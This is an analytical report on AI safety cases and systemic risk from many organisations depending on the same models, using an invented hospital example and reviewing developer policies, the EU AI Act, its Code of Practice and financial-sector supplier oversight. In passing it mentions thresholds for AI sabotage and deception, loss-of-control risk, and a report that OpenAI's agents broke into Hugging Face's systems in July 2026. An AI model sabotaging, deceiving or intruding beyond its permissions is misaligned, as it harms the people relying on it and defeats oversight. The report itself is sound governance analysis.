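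Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how AI developers could write safety cases with four parts. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. The objectives define "safe enough". In one illustration, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims and explain why these claims are sufficient. The evidence, such as test results and expert judgements, supports the claims directly.

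A reviewer has to check that the evidence supports the claims and that the claims, if true, would be enough to meet the objective. Systemic risks can leave the objective unmet even when every claim is true.

### How an inability argument works

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it couldn't cause severe harm even without safeguards. Such an inability argument runs roughly as follows:

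1. These are the severe harms that the model might cause.
2. Each of them requires a certain capability.
3. Tests show that the model lacks those capabilities.
4. The risk of releasing the model is therefore acceptable.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of a safety case for cyberattack risk. The developer first lists ways someone could misuse the model, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The developer then concentrates on the easiest ones, since a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. For example, someone with no security expertise might use the model to look for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't make this person as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity.

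The developer then chooses practice tasks to stand in for a real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a test system to find hidden text. The model may attempt these alone, under human supervision or as an assistant to human volunteers. If the results stay below the apprentice's level in every set-up, and the exercises are a good guide to real attacks, the developer can conclude that the model adds no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can test for unfamiliar kinds in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case.

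A full safety case would also cover other areas, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The template leaves them out but marks where a developer would have to argue that no major area is missing and that acceptable risks in each area don't add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessments for this, including those by governments. If the list of areas left out systemic risk, the argument that no major area is missing would fail. Adding up the risks in each area wouldn't be enough either, because the template covers different risks from one model, while systemic risk depends on all the models in use.

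Inability arguments are already becoming unavailable for the strongest models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Buhl and colleagues had expected this to happen eventually. A developer in that position can instead argue that safeguards prevent harm, that the model reliably avoids causing harm, or that other AI systems have verified that the model is safe.

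These alternatives don't solve the problem, because they also concern one system. The argument from reliability comes closest, since it must cover faults as well as misuse. But a model could be reliable enough for any one hospital and still fail in 60 hospitals on the same day.

### What the leading developers test for

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. These policies have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

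The main policies of the three leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Main areas with thresholds | Role of reach in the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with harmful goals; automated research | One threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily, but only if it could also carry out sabotage |
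| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None in the levels themselves; the scope of a release matters once a model reaches a misuse level |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | None |

Google DeepMind's policy contains an almost complete inability argument. If a model reaches none of the listed levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable for release because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. That judgement covers only the risks in the framework, and Google has separate policies for others, so it is not a finding that the model is safe in every respect.

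OpenAI's criteria are sensible for deciding which abilities to test, but they show why shared dependence doesn't appear on such lists. The company tracks a capability most closely if the resulting harm is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if tests of the model can measure how close the danger is. Those tests can't measure how many hospitals have bought the model. To count as new, the harm must also have been impossible with the tools of around 2021, and a bad update to ordinary records software could already have disrupted many hospitals then.

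Anthropic comes closest to including reach. It calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds, and one of them applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. But the systems must also have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive people, because Anthropic is concerned about deliberate or inadvertent sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The threshold therefore wouldn't cover a medical-record summariser with a bug, no matter how many hospitals used it.

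OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. There the term covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, including cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A failure across many hospitals could exceed those figures without fitting any of the four categories. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

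### The same model in one hospital and in sixty

In a hypothetical country with 100 hospitals, each hospital admits 1,000 patients a week and could take 1,100 in an emergency. A developer offers them a model that summarises patients' records. The model can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a network, and it is below every threshold in the table.

Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an update makes the model leave out so many drug allergies that hospitals have to switch it off until the developer fixes it. A hospital that has come to rely on the model can admit only 700 patients a week without it.

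If only one of the 100 hospitals uses the model, it turns away 300 patients a week. The other 99 have room for 9,900, so everybody finds a bed. If 60 hospitals use it, they turn away 18,000 patients a week, but the other 40 have room for only 4,000. That leaves 14,000 people a week without a bed. If 2% of them die as a result and the fault takes four weeks to repair, it causes about 1,120 deaths.

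Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of one in ten million a year for an event with 1,000 deaths. Here the chance is one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Yet the model is the one the single hospital used, so repeating the developer's tests for weapons and hacking would give the same results. The inability argument fails because it depends on every severe harm requiring a dangerous capability, and this harm required only a useful product that many hospitals trusted.

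The danger also appears only past a threshold. While 25 or fewer hospitals use the model, the other hospitals can take every patient turned away because of it. Each hospital after the 25th leaves another 400 people a week without a bed, because it can't admit 300 patients and can no longer offer 100 emergency places. The 26th hospital buys the same product as the first, on the same terms and with the same test results, so nobody involved in the purchase would notice that anything had changed.

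These figures are invented, and real hospitals would postpone routine operations before turning away emergencies, so fewer people would die than the example suggests. But if enough of any system with limited spare capacity is affected, the rest can no longer make up for the lost capacity.

Counting each model's users separately would not be enough to find that point. Suppose the 60 hospitals are divided equally among five models from five developers. Each developer could truthfully show that the country would cope if the 12 hospitals using its model had to switch it off. But if all five models misread a new format for allergy records in the same week, all 60 hospitals would lose their summaries at once, and 14,000 patients a week would again go without a bed. This could happen even if each safety case were correct about its own model.

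Arthur Goemans, the first author of the cyber template, also led the 2026 paper arguing that nobody can predict the effects of wide deployment by studying one model. Goemans and colleagues add that these effects are hard to forecast because researchers struggle even to establish current conditions.

Comparing a new model with those already available can make a safety case more likely to miss systemic risks. When Google DeepMind judges whether safeguards have made the risk of misuse acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for misuse, because an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. But when people already depend on many similar models, another one can add more risk than it otherwise would, because it may replace a different system that would have kept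 working when the others failed.

### What safety-case researchers already concede

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge these risks. They write in a footnote that capabilities are "far from the only risk factor", and that a safety case may also need arguments about system failures in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. They also list systemic risks among the open questions for inability arguments, and cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on structural causes. Their definition of catastrophe could include a systemic failure, since it covers major disruption to the social and political order.

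The researchers who design these safety cases focus on capabilities because developers' existing policies do, and because the methods for testing capabilities are relatively well established. They think developers can already make reasonable inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and can improve the method with experience. These are practical reasons to start with capabilities, and they don't imply that the other risks are smaller. But the approach is somewhat circular, because researchers design safety cases around developers' policies, and OpenAI's policy gives most attention to dangers that capability tests can measure.

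In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traditional safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the broader criticism that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. They argue that aviation engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development, and not just because it didn't crash in tests. AI developers, by contrast, mostly use safety cases to show at release that testers found no dangerous capability.

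They also criticise the cyber template. Its claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence of monitoring and response plans, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Traditional safety practice would start with hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and track them from early design until the system is retired. A safety engineer at a hospital would ask what happens if a patient summary leaves out an allergy, whether or not the model could help a hacker. The engineer would record the hazard in a log, along with the measures to control it. As Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, Buhl and colleagues do recommend starting a safety case during development and updating it after release, but they discuss this only briefly.

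A better hazard analysis of each system would not be enough to deal with shared dependence. Two neighbouring hospitals that rely on the same system might each reasonably write in their hazard log that, in an emergency, they will send patients to the other. Feakins and colleagues don't address this problem. Their worked example analyses one AI system and covers help with weapons and deliberate deception by the model, the kinds of danger that existing AI safety cases already emphasise.

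### Whether capability is a good warning sign

One defence of capability tests is that organisations adopt capable models more readily, so rising capability gives early warning of dependence. This has some support, since better models tend to be more widely used and to have more strongly correlated errors. It is therefore reasonable to ask who is likely to start relying on a model when its general ability improves greatly.

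Capability thresholds are a poor guide to how widely an AI system will be adopted. They mostly concern rare skills such as designing weapons, while a hospital chooses software for its price, its convenience and how well it works with existing records. Hospitals can also widely adopt a weak product, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

Goemans and colleagues consider the related objection that the underlying model still limits what anyone can build with it. They accept that many of the best-known AI agents and hacking tools used models at or near the frontier. But an older, cheaper model may be good enough for summarizing records, and hospitals could keep depending on it for years after its developer has moved its safety testing to newer models.

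### Whether a safety case could limit reach

Defenders of safety cases could reply that the hospital example shows only that the scope was badly written. A developer could state that its case holds only while no more than 25 of the 100 hospitals use the model. Buhl and colleagues recommend that the scope specify which changes, such as expanding access, require a new version of the case, and they mention medical diagnosis as a use that a case might exclude. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to recording foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

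Such a limit would catch the growth from one hospital to 60, but current policies mostly use other triggers. To decide whether a new version of a released model needs a full reassessment, Google DeepMind considers whether it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and whether this could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. The faulty update in the example makes the model worse, so it might not trigger a reassessment. Ordinary quality checks could still find the fault, but they are separate from the test for dangerous capabilities.

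A developer may also not know how many hospitals use its model. If another company builds the record summariser, the developer sees that company's requests but not necessarily its customers' names. Wider use of other models can also invalidate a model's safety case. In the example with five models, the first developer could stay at 12 hospitals and still become part of a national problem when its competitors reach 12 each.

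A limit on reach has to apply before hospitals become dependent on the model. If the developer discovered that 60 hospitals were using its model and withdrew it overnight to comply with the safety case, the hospitals would lose as much capacity as after the faulty update, and 14,000 patients a week would again have no bed. If the developer has released the model openly, it can't effectively withdraw it, as Goemans and colleagues point out in the cyber template. They suggest that the safety case for an open model therefore needs more foresight.

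### Who should be responsible

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, offer a principled reason for developers to leave systemic risks to others. Writing for Google DeepMind, they divide the sources of harm from AI into four areas:

- misuse, when a user deliberately causes harm
- misalignment, when an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent
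- mistakes, when an AI system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm
- structural risks, which arise from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, and which changing one person or one system would not have prevented

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It argues that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions, and each may need its own approach. It also argues that some technical work on misuse and misalignment will help with structural risks, for example by giving regulators ways to control how models behave. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the paper, and he and Zwetsloot had argued in 2019 that analysts paid too little attention to structural causes, so the team probably knew about these risks when it left them out.

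Much of this argument is persuasive. A developer can't run a hospital's emergency drills, and few people would want it to decide which hospitals may buy which products. A government can require hospitals to keep spare capacity and can examine all developers' products together. It also has a democratic claim to decide how much risk the country should accept.

But under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the hospital fault is arguably a mistake rather than a structural risk, because a more careful test of the update would have prevented it. They leave mistakes out of their paper too, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. They recommend staged deployment, among other measures. If the developer sent each update to five hospitals first and waited, the fault could appear while the other 95 were still able to help.

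If hospitals all use a hosted model that changes for everyone at once, only the developer, or a company that hosts the model for it, can introduce an update in stages. A regulator could order staged updates but would need the developer to carry them out. So although governments and hospitals have to do much of the work, developers control some of the most effective measures and hold data that the others need.

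Anthropic has also concluded that there are limits to what one company can promise. The first version of its safety policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that the overall risk depends on several developers. Anthropic was mainly concerned about competitors with weak safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to shared dependence, because a safety case for one company's models can't establish that the total risk is acceptable.

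### What a systemic safety case would need to show

A safety case for shared dependence would cover a whole service, such as a country's hospitals, and every AI product it relies on, rather than a single model. Its objective might be that AI failures have less than an agreed chance of leaving more than 1,000 patients a week without a bed. No developer has enough information to write such a case alone, so a health ministry or regulator would probably have to assemble it.

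The argument would need claims about at least four factors: share of use, error correlation, working substitutes and recovery time. Changing any of these changes the outcome in the example, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

| Claim | Effect in the hospital example | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| No model serves too large a share of hospitals | With at most 25 hospitals on one model, the others can take all the patients it causes them to turn away | Developers know their direct customers; software companies know which hospitals use their products |
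| Different models rarely fail together | If two models that fail separately serve 30 hospitals each, one failure leaves 2,000 patients a week without a bed instead of 14,000 | Hospitals have records of real failures; developers know which models share data or components; researchers can compare errors |
| Hospitals have working substitutes | If each hospital can still admit 950 patients a week without the model, everyone finds a bed even when 60 hospitals use it | Hospitals, if they practise working without the model; other suppliers, for their spare capacity |
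| Service recovers quickly | If the repair takes one day instead of four weeks, deaths fall from about 1,120 to about 40 | Developers and cloud companies know how fast they can restore an older version; hospitals know how long it takes to recheck records |

The claims depend on one another. Two models are better than one only if they don't fail together, and having two roughly doubles the chance that at least one fails in a given year. A quick repair by the developer helps little if hospitals then need a month to find every affected record. As in the cyber template, someone would have to argue that the claims are sufficient together and look for causes that could make several fail at once, such as a cloud outage that disables both models and the tools for restoring them.

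Evidence about share of use is probably the easiest to collect because sales and usage records already exist, although they are scattered among companies that may regard them as commercial secrets. Goemans and colleagues recommend privacy-preserving ways to share usage statistics, and suggest that developers work with economists, social scientists and platform companies to understand the effects of wide deployment. Evidence about substitutes is harder to obtain, because a written emergency plan only describes what staff are supposed to do. A hospital would have to run a drill with the model switched off to find out whether it can admit 950 patients.

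The regulator would also have to decide what to do when the 26th hospital wants to buy the model. Refusing would seem unfair, since this hospital is no more careless than the 25 that bought it earlier. The regulator could instead let every hospital buy it, provided each keeps enough trained staff and working equipment to manage without it. In the example, all 60 hospitals could then use the model, because during a failure they would turn away only 3,000 patients a week, and the other 40 hospitals have room for 4,000.

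## How EU law and financial regulation treat widely used AI

EU law deals with widely used AI in two largely separate ways. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, regulates "systemic risk" but ties the term to what the most advanced models can do. Financial rules let authorities oversee a supplier because many banks and insurers depend on it, whatever its technology can do. The UK has similar financial rules.

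### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues find three conditions in the Act's definition of a systemic risk:

- **Specificity:** the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- **Impact:** it significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
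- **Spread:** it can propagate at scale through the products and services that companies build on the models.

The definition includes reach only as one way to meet the impact condition. A faulty record summariser used in 60 of a country's 100 hospitals could plausibly meet the conditions on impact and spread. Whether it meets the remaining condition depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could have three meanings.

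On the strictest reading, a risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose that kind of risk at all. This would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On a looser reading, the risk only has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. On the loosest, it only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if ordinary models can do it too.

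The loosest reading could include the hospital fault, because leading models also write summaries. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a definition this broad, but they conclude that the middle reading fits the law best, partly because official guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as ones that only the most advanced models have. On that reading, a fault is not a systemic risk in law if it is about as likely and as harmful in an ordinary model as in a leading one, however many hospitals it affects.

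A risk can also stop being systemic in law without getting any smaller. If hospitals keep using the same model while developers release better ones, the model will eventually no longer be among the most advanced, even though the hospitals depend on it as much as before.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) by the number of pieces of text the model learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the text raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it. The calculation does not include the number of users.

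EU law gives developers of models with systemic risk, whom it calls "providers", four main duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025). Developers of less advanced general-purpose models mainly have to document them and comply with copyright law.

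The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

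These criteria are the closest the classification rules come to regulating dependence, but a count of users can be a crude measure of it. The sixty hospitals in the example are far fewer than 10,000 businesses, even if they treat most of a country's patients. If they all buy their summariser from one software company, the model's developer might have only one registered business user. The Commission can weigh other criteria, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the annex remains tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models. The words "or an impact" might support a broader approach, though the Commission's legal case would be stronger if the model were also highly capable.

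Hacker and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to regulate only some models. A computing threshold is easy to apply, spares small companies and lets officials concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. They object to building that choice into the definition of systemic risk, because that implies other models can't cause any. They want the Act to define the risk first and then state separately which models have to meet the extra duties.

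### The law and its enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. None of the changes that Help Net Security lists affects the definition of systemic risk. But the delay matters for widely used AI because the high-risk rules apply to certain uses whether or not the underlying model is advanced.

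The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter's account doesn't mention the Commission asking how many hospitals or banks depend on a model. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders, which warns that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and calls for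 the EU to develop the means to check them.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, including Zacherl. Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

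For a model with systemic risk, the safety chapter sets out this process:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
2. **Describe scenarios.** The developer works out how each risk could lead to harm.
3. **Analyse each risk.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It keeps monitoring the model after release.
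4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria it has already set.
5. **Act on the decision.** If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards or restricts or withdraws the model, and then repeats the assessment.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** It explains its assessment before release and reports serious incidents afterwards.

Several parts of the Code concern wide use, but they carry different weight:

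| What the Code lists | Its role in the assessment |
|---|---|
| The four specified risks | The developer must always assess them |
| Major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, concentration of power | Examples the developer must draw on when looking for other risks |
| Numbers of business users and end-users, interactions with other AI models, poor reliability | Possible sources of a risk |
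| Greater danger with wider reach, cascades | Features that can contribute to a risk's being systemic |
| A link to high-impact capabilities, a significant effect on the EU market, the potential to spread at scale | Essential features of a systemic risk |

The last row limits the effect of the others. A developer that followed the Code could recognise that a fault in its summariser might disrupt a critical sector, and that the danger grows with the number of hospitals using the model. It could still conclude that the fault isn't a systemic risk under the Code because it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

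If the risk did qualify, the developer would have some choice in how to judge it. For the four specified risks, the Code requires the developer to define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it can add other measures. For any other risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so it could set a limit on the share of hospitals that use its model. The Code also suggests expanding access gradually as evidence from monitoring comes in, which would help catch a fault before most hospitals had it.

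Mandatory incident reports could reveal a failure that nobody had assessed beforehand. If a covered model contributes to a death, the developer must report it within ten days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If five developers reported in the same week that their models had missed patients' allergies, the AI Office could notice that the models had failed together, even if each developer knew only about its own, but patients would already have been harmed.

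### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

The Code allows a developer to do less work on a new model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. For example, the developer need not arrange outside evaluations of a risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk. To qualify, the model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
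- The model scores no higher than the older one on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

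Suppose one hospital uses the older model and 60 will use the new one. Even if the models' benchmark scores are identical, a failure in 60 hospitals at once might count as a materially different scenario, and the wider use could be reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased. The rule therefore covers more than test scores. A careful developer could catch the problem, but only if it treats the failure as a systemic risk and considers who will use the model.

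The rule also treats similarity to an earlier model as reassuring, which makes sense for weapons risks but can be misleading for shared errors. The older model will often come from the same developer, because that developer has the detailed knowledge needed for the comparison. If some hospitals use the old model and others the new one, a weakness that both models share could affect all of them.

### Hugging Face's objection

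The Code's treatment of wide use was controversial from the first draft. In December 2024, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the draft "nearly entirely misses" the likely main source of systemic harm. The company expected this harm to be unintended and to come from businesses deploying immature or unsuitable AI on an unprecedented scale.

Hugging Face gave the CrowdStrike outage as an example of the failures it had in mind, and imagined a similar one caused by faulty AI-written code. It also read "high-impact capabilities" more broadly than Hacker and colleagues think the law allows. On its reading, the term could cover a system similar to the hospital summariser, marketed as able to summarise someone's history well enough to decide on their benefits.

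Hugging Face proposed organising the draft's six systemic risks around three causes: inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, information security problems that grow with scale, and abuse on a much larger scale. It also wanted independent researchers to have more say in which risks took priority, because it thought the draft followed the priorities of a few large developers. The company had an interest in the outcome, since many smaller developers share their models on its site and would find extra duties harder to afford.

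The final Code partly addresses this objection. It lists poor reliability and uses that don't match a model's abilities as possible sources of risk, and includes major accidents among its examples. But it cuts the list of risks that a developer must always assess to four. Large-scale discrimination and automated AI research were on the draft list but now appear only elsewhere in the Code. Accidental harm from wide deployment is not one of the four either.

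Later events have weakened another part of Hugging Face's objection, which called loss of control speculative and help with chemical and biological weapons still a remote concern. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The company was right that the draft neglected harm from deployment, but it should not have treated some of the capability risks as distractions.

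### The case for a narrow focus

Zacherl and the other experts who led the drafting of the Code defend its focus on the most advanced models, arguing that they could not drop it because the Act treats being specific to advanced capabilities as central to systemic risk. They drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5–15 developers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or consider other thresholds based on capability.

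One practical reason for this is the limited number of officials. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, enough to assign ten to each of ten developers but only one to each of a hundred. In Soares's article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strong enforcement, also argues for concentrating on the few developers of the most capable models.

Another advantage of capability tiers is that developers must set them in advance, which CSET notes prevents a company from relaxing its standards shortly before a release. CSET considers the safety chapter far more rigorous than the industry's practices in 2025, but observes that developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and publish little that outsiders could use to check their reasoning.

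These are good reasons to put the most dangerous capabilities first, but weaker reasons to leave out shared dependence, which is no less dangerous when officials are focused on other risks. However, adding it to every developer's assessment would not achieve much, because no developer has enough information to assess it alone.

### How the Digital Services Act uses reach

Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess four groups of risks:

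- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health and minors, and gender-based violence

The two laws therefore use reach differently. Under the Digital Services Act, the number of users determines which companies have to assess their systemic risks, regardless of how advanced their technology is or whether a rival develops something better. The AI Act instead concerns how a risk spreads from a model into the products built on it, and also requires an effect on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues object to this requirement, arguing that large-scale discrimination or false information can do serious harm without an obvious economic effect.

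The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks without defining the term, which critics say leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. It also wouldn't cover the hospital summariser, which is neither a platform nor a search engine.

Hacker and colleagues think systemic risk can arise at four levels, and the Digital Services Act best fits one of them, the combination of a model and a platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into X over Grok, the AI tool built into the platform, after manipulated sexual images appeared there. Hacker and colleagues worry that a developer may examine only its model and a platform only its content, and that neither will consider how the platform spreads what the model produces. They recommend assessing the model and platform together.

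Neither law deals well with several models failing at once, because both mainly require each company to assess its own model or service. The AI Act's Code lists interactions between models as a source of risk, but five hospital models can share a weakness without interacting.

### When financial authorities can oversee a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to regulating shared dependence. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, and it allows the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to designate a technology supplier as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the criteria, including the supplier's systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and whether customers have suitable alternatives.

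A supplier with a modest contract at each of several hundred banks could therefore be critical even if no single bank considers it critical and its software has no unusual abilities.

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which are suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. The Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. Financial firms in both the EU and the UK remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

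| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* names all 19 critical providers in the EU, and Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, names all nine in the UK. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, so the lists include some AI developers' parent companies or cloud businesses. But neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, and the UK regulators oversee only specific services, not whole companies.

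On 2 December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the EU authorities' joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies were likely to meet its criteria in future and were interested in joining, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. He gave no timetable. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

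For now, EU supervisors influence AI developers mainly through the developers' customers. In July 2026 they published a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI models. It placed no new legal duties on developers, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* predicts that it will affect what financial firms demand in their contracts. DORA already requires those contracts to cover audits, backup arrangements, subcontractors and the right to leave, among other things. If a bank asks and its software supplier responds, these requirements could help the bank find out which developer's model the supplier relies on.

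### What financial oversight can and can't do

Designation gives authorities information and powers that a single bank lacks. Under DORA, they can inspect and investigate a supplier and recommend changes. They can also impose financial penalties in some circumstances. National authorities can require banks to stop using a service if serious problems persist. UK regulators can set rules for designated suppliers, which must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

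DORA also produces data on failures at many firms. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* says financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. Two-thirds of them caused little or no disruption. About 29% of all the incidents originated with outside providers. Two events, a payment-system outage and a power cut in Spain and Portugal, each led to many reports. Supervisors can therefore see some shared failures that would look like separate problems to the firms involved.

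Oversight does not prevent every outage. CNA reports that a Google Cloud failure affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Both companies had been on the EU's list for about a year. Nobody can tell from these two cases whether outages would have been worse or more frequent without oversight.

Switching AI suppliers may also fail to fix an error, because the new model may make the same mistake. Cloud computing mostly doesn't have this problem. Supervisors consider whether customers could replace a supplier, which is sensible if the danger is an outage, since a bank that loses access to one model might be able to switch to another within a day. But five developers could each look easy to replace, and none might seem critical, even though their models would all approve the same bad loans.

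The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes the UK regime as focused on the resilience of critical services. Such oversight would handle a model that stops working more easily than one that is always available but gives every bank the same wrong answer.

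## How systemic risks can be measured and reduced

An invented example can show how an assessor might measure dependence on AI. A national payments network carries 10 million payments a day, of which about 2,000 are attempted frauds. An AI model checks every payment and holds about 10,000 a day for staff to review. If the model fails, the network can switch to a backup from another developer. To find out how much protection the backup gives, an assessor could take five steps:

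1. Map which services depend on which models and clouds.
2. Test whether the two models fail on the same cases.
3. Rehearse a day on which the main model is unavailable or wrong.
4. Measure how long recovery takes.
5. Collect incidents from many organisations.

The results would be evidence for a safety case that covers a whole service rather than one model.

### Mapping what depends on what

The network can list its own software, the models behind it and the clouds that run them. Only a regulator can combine that list with those of banks, shops and hospitals. The combined list should record what would stop without each dependency and how soon, because measures of market concentration such as the Herfindahl index don't show this.

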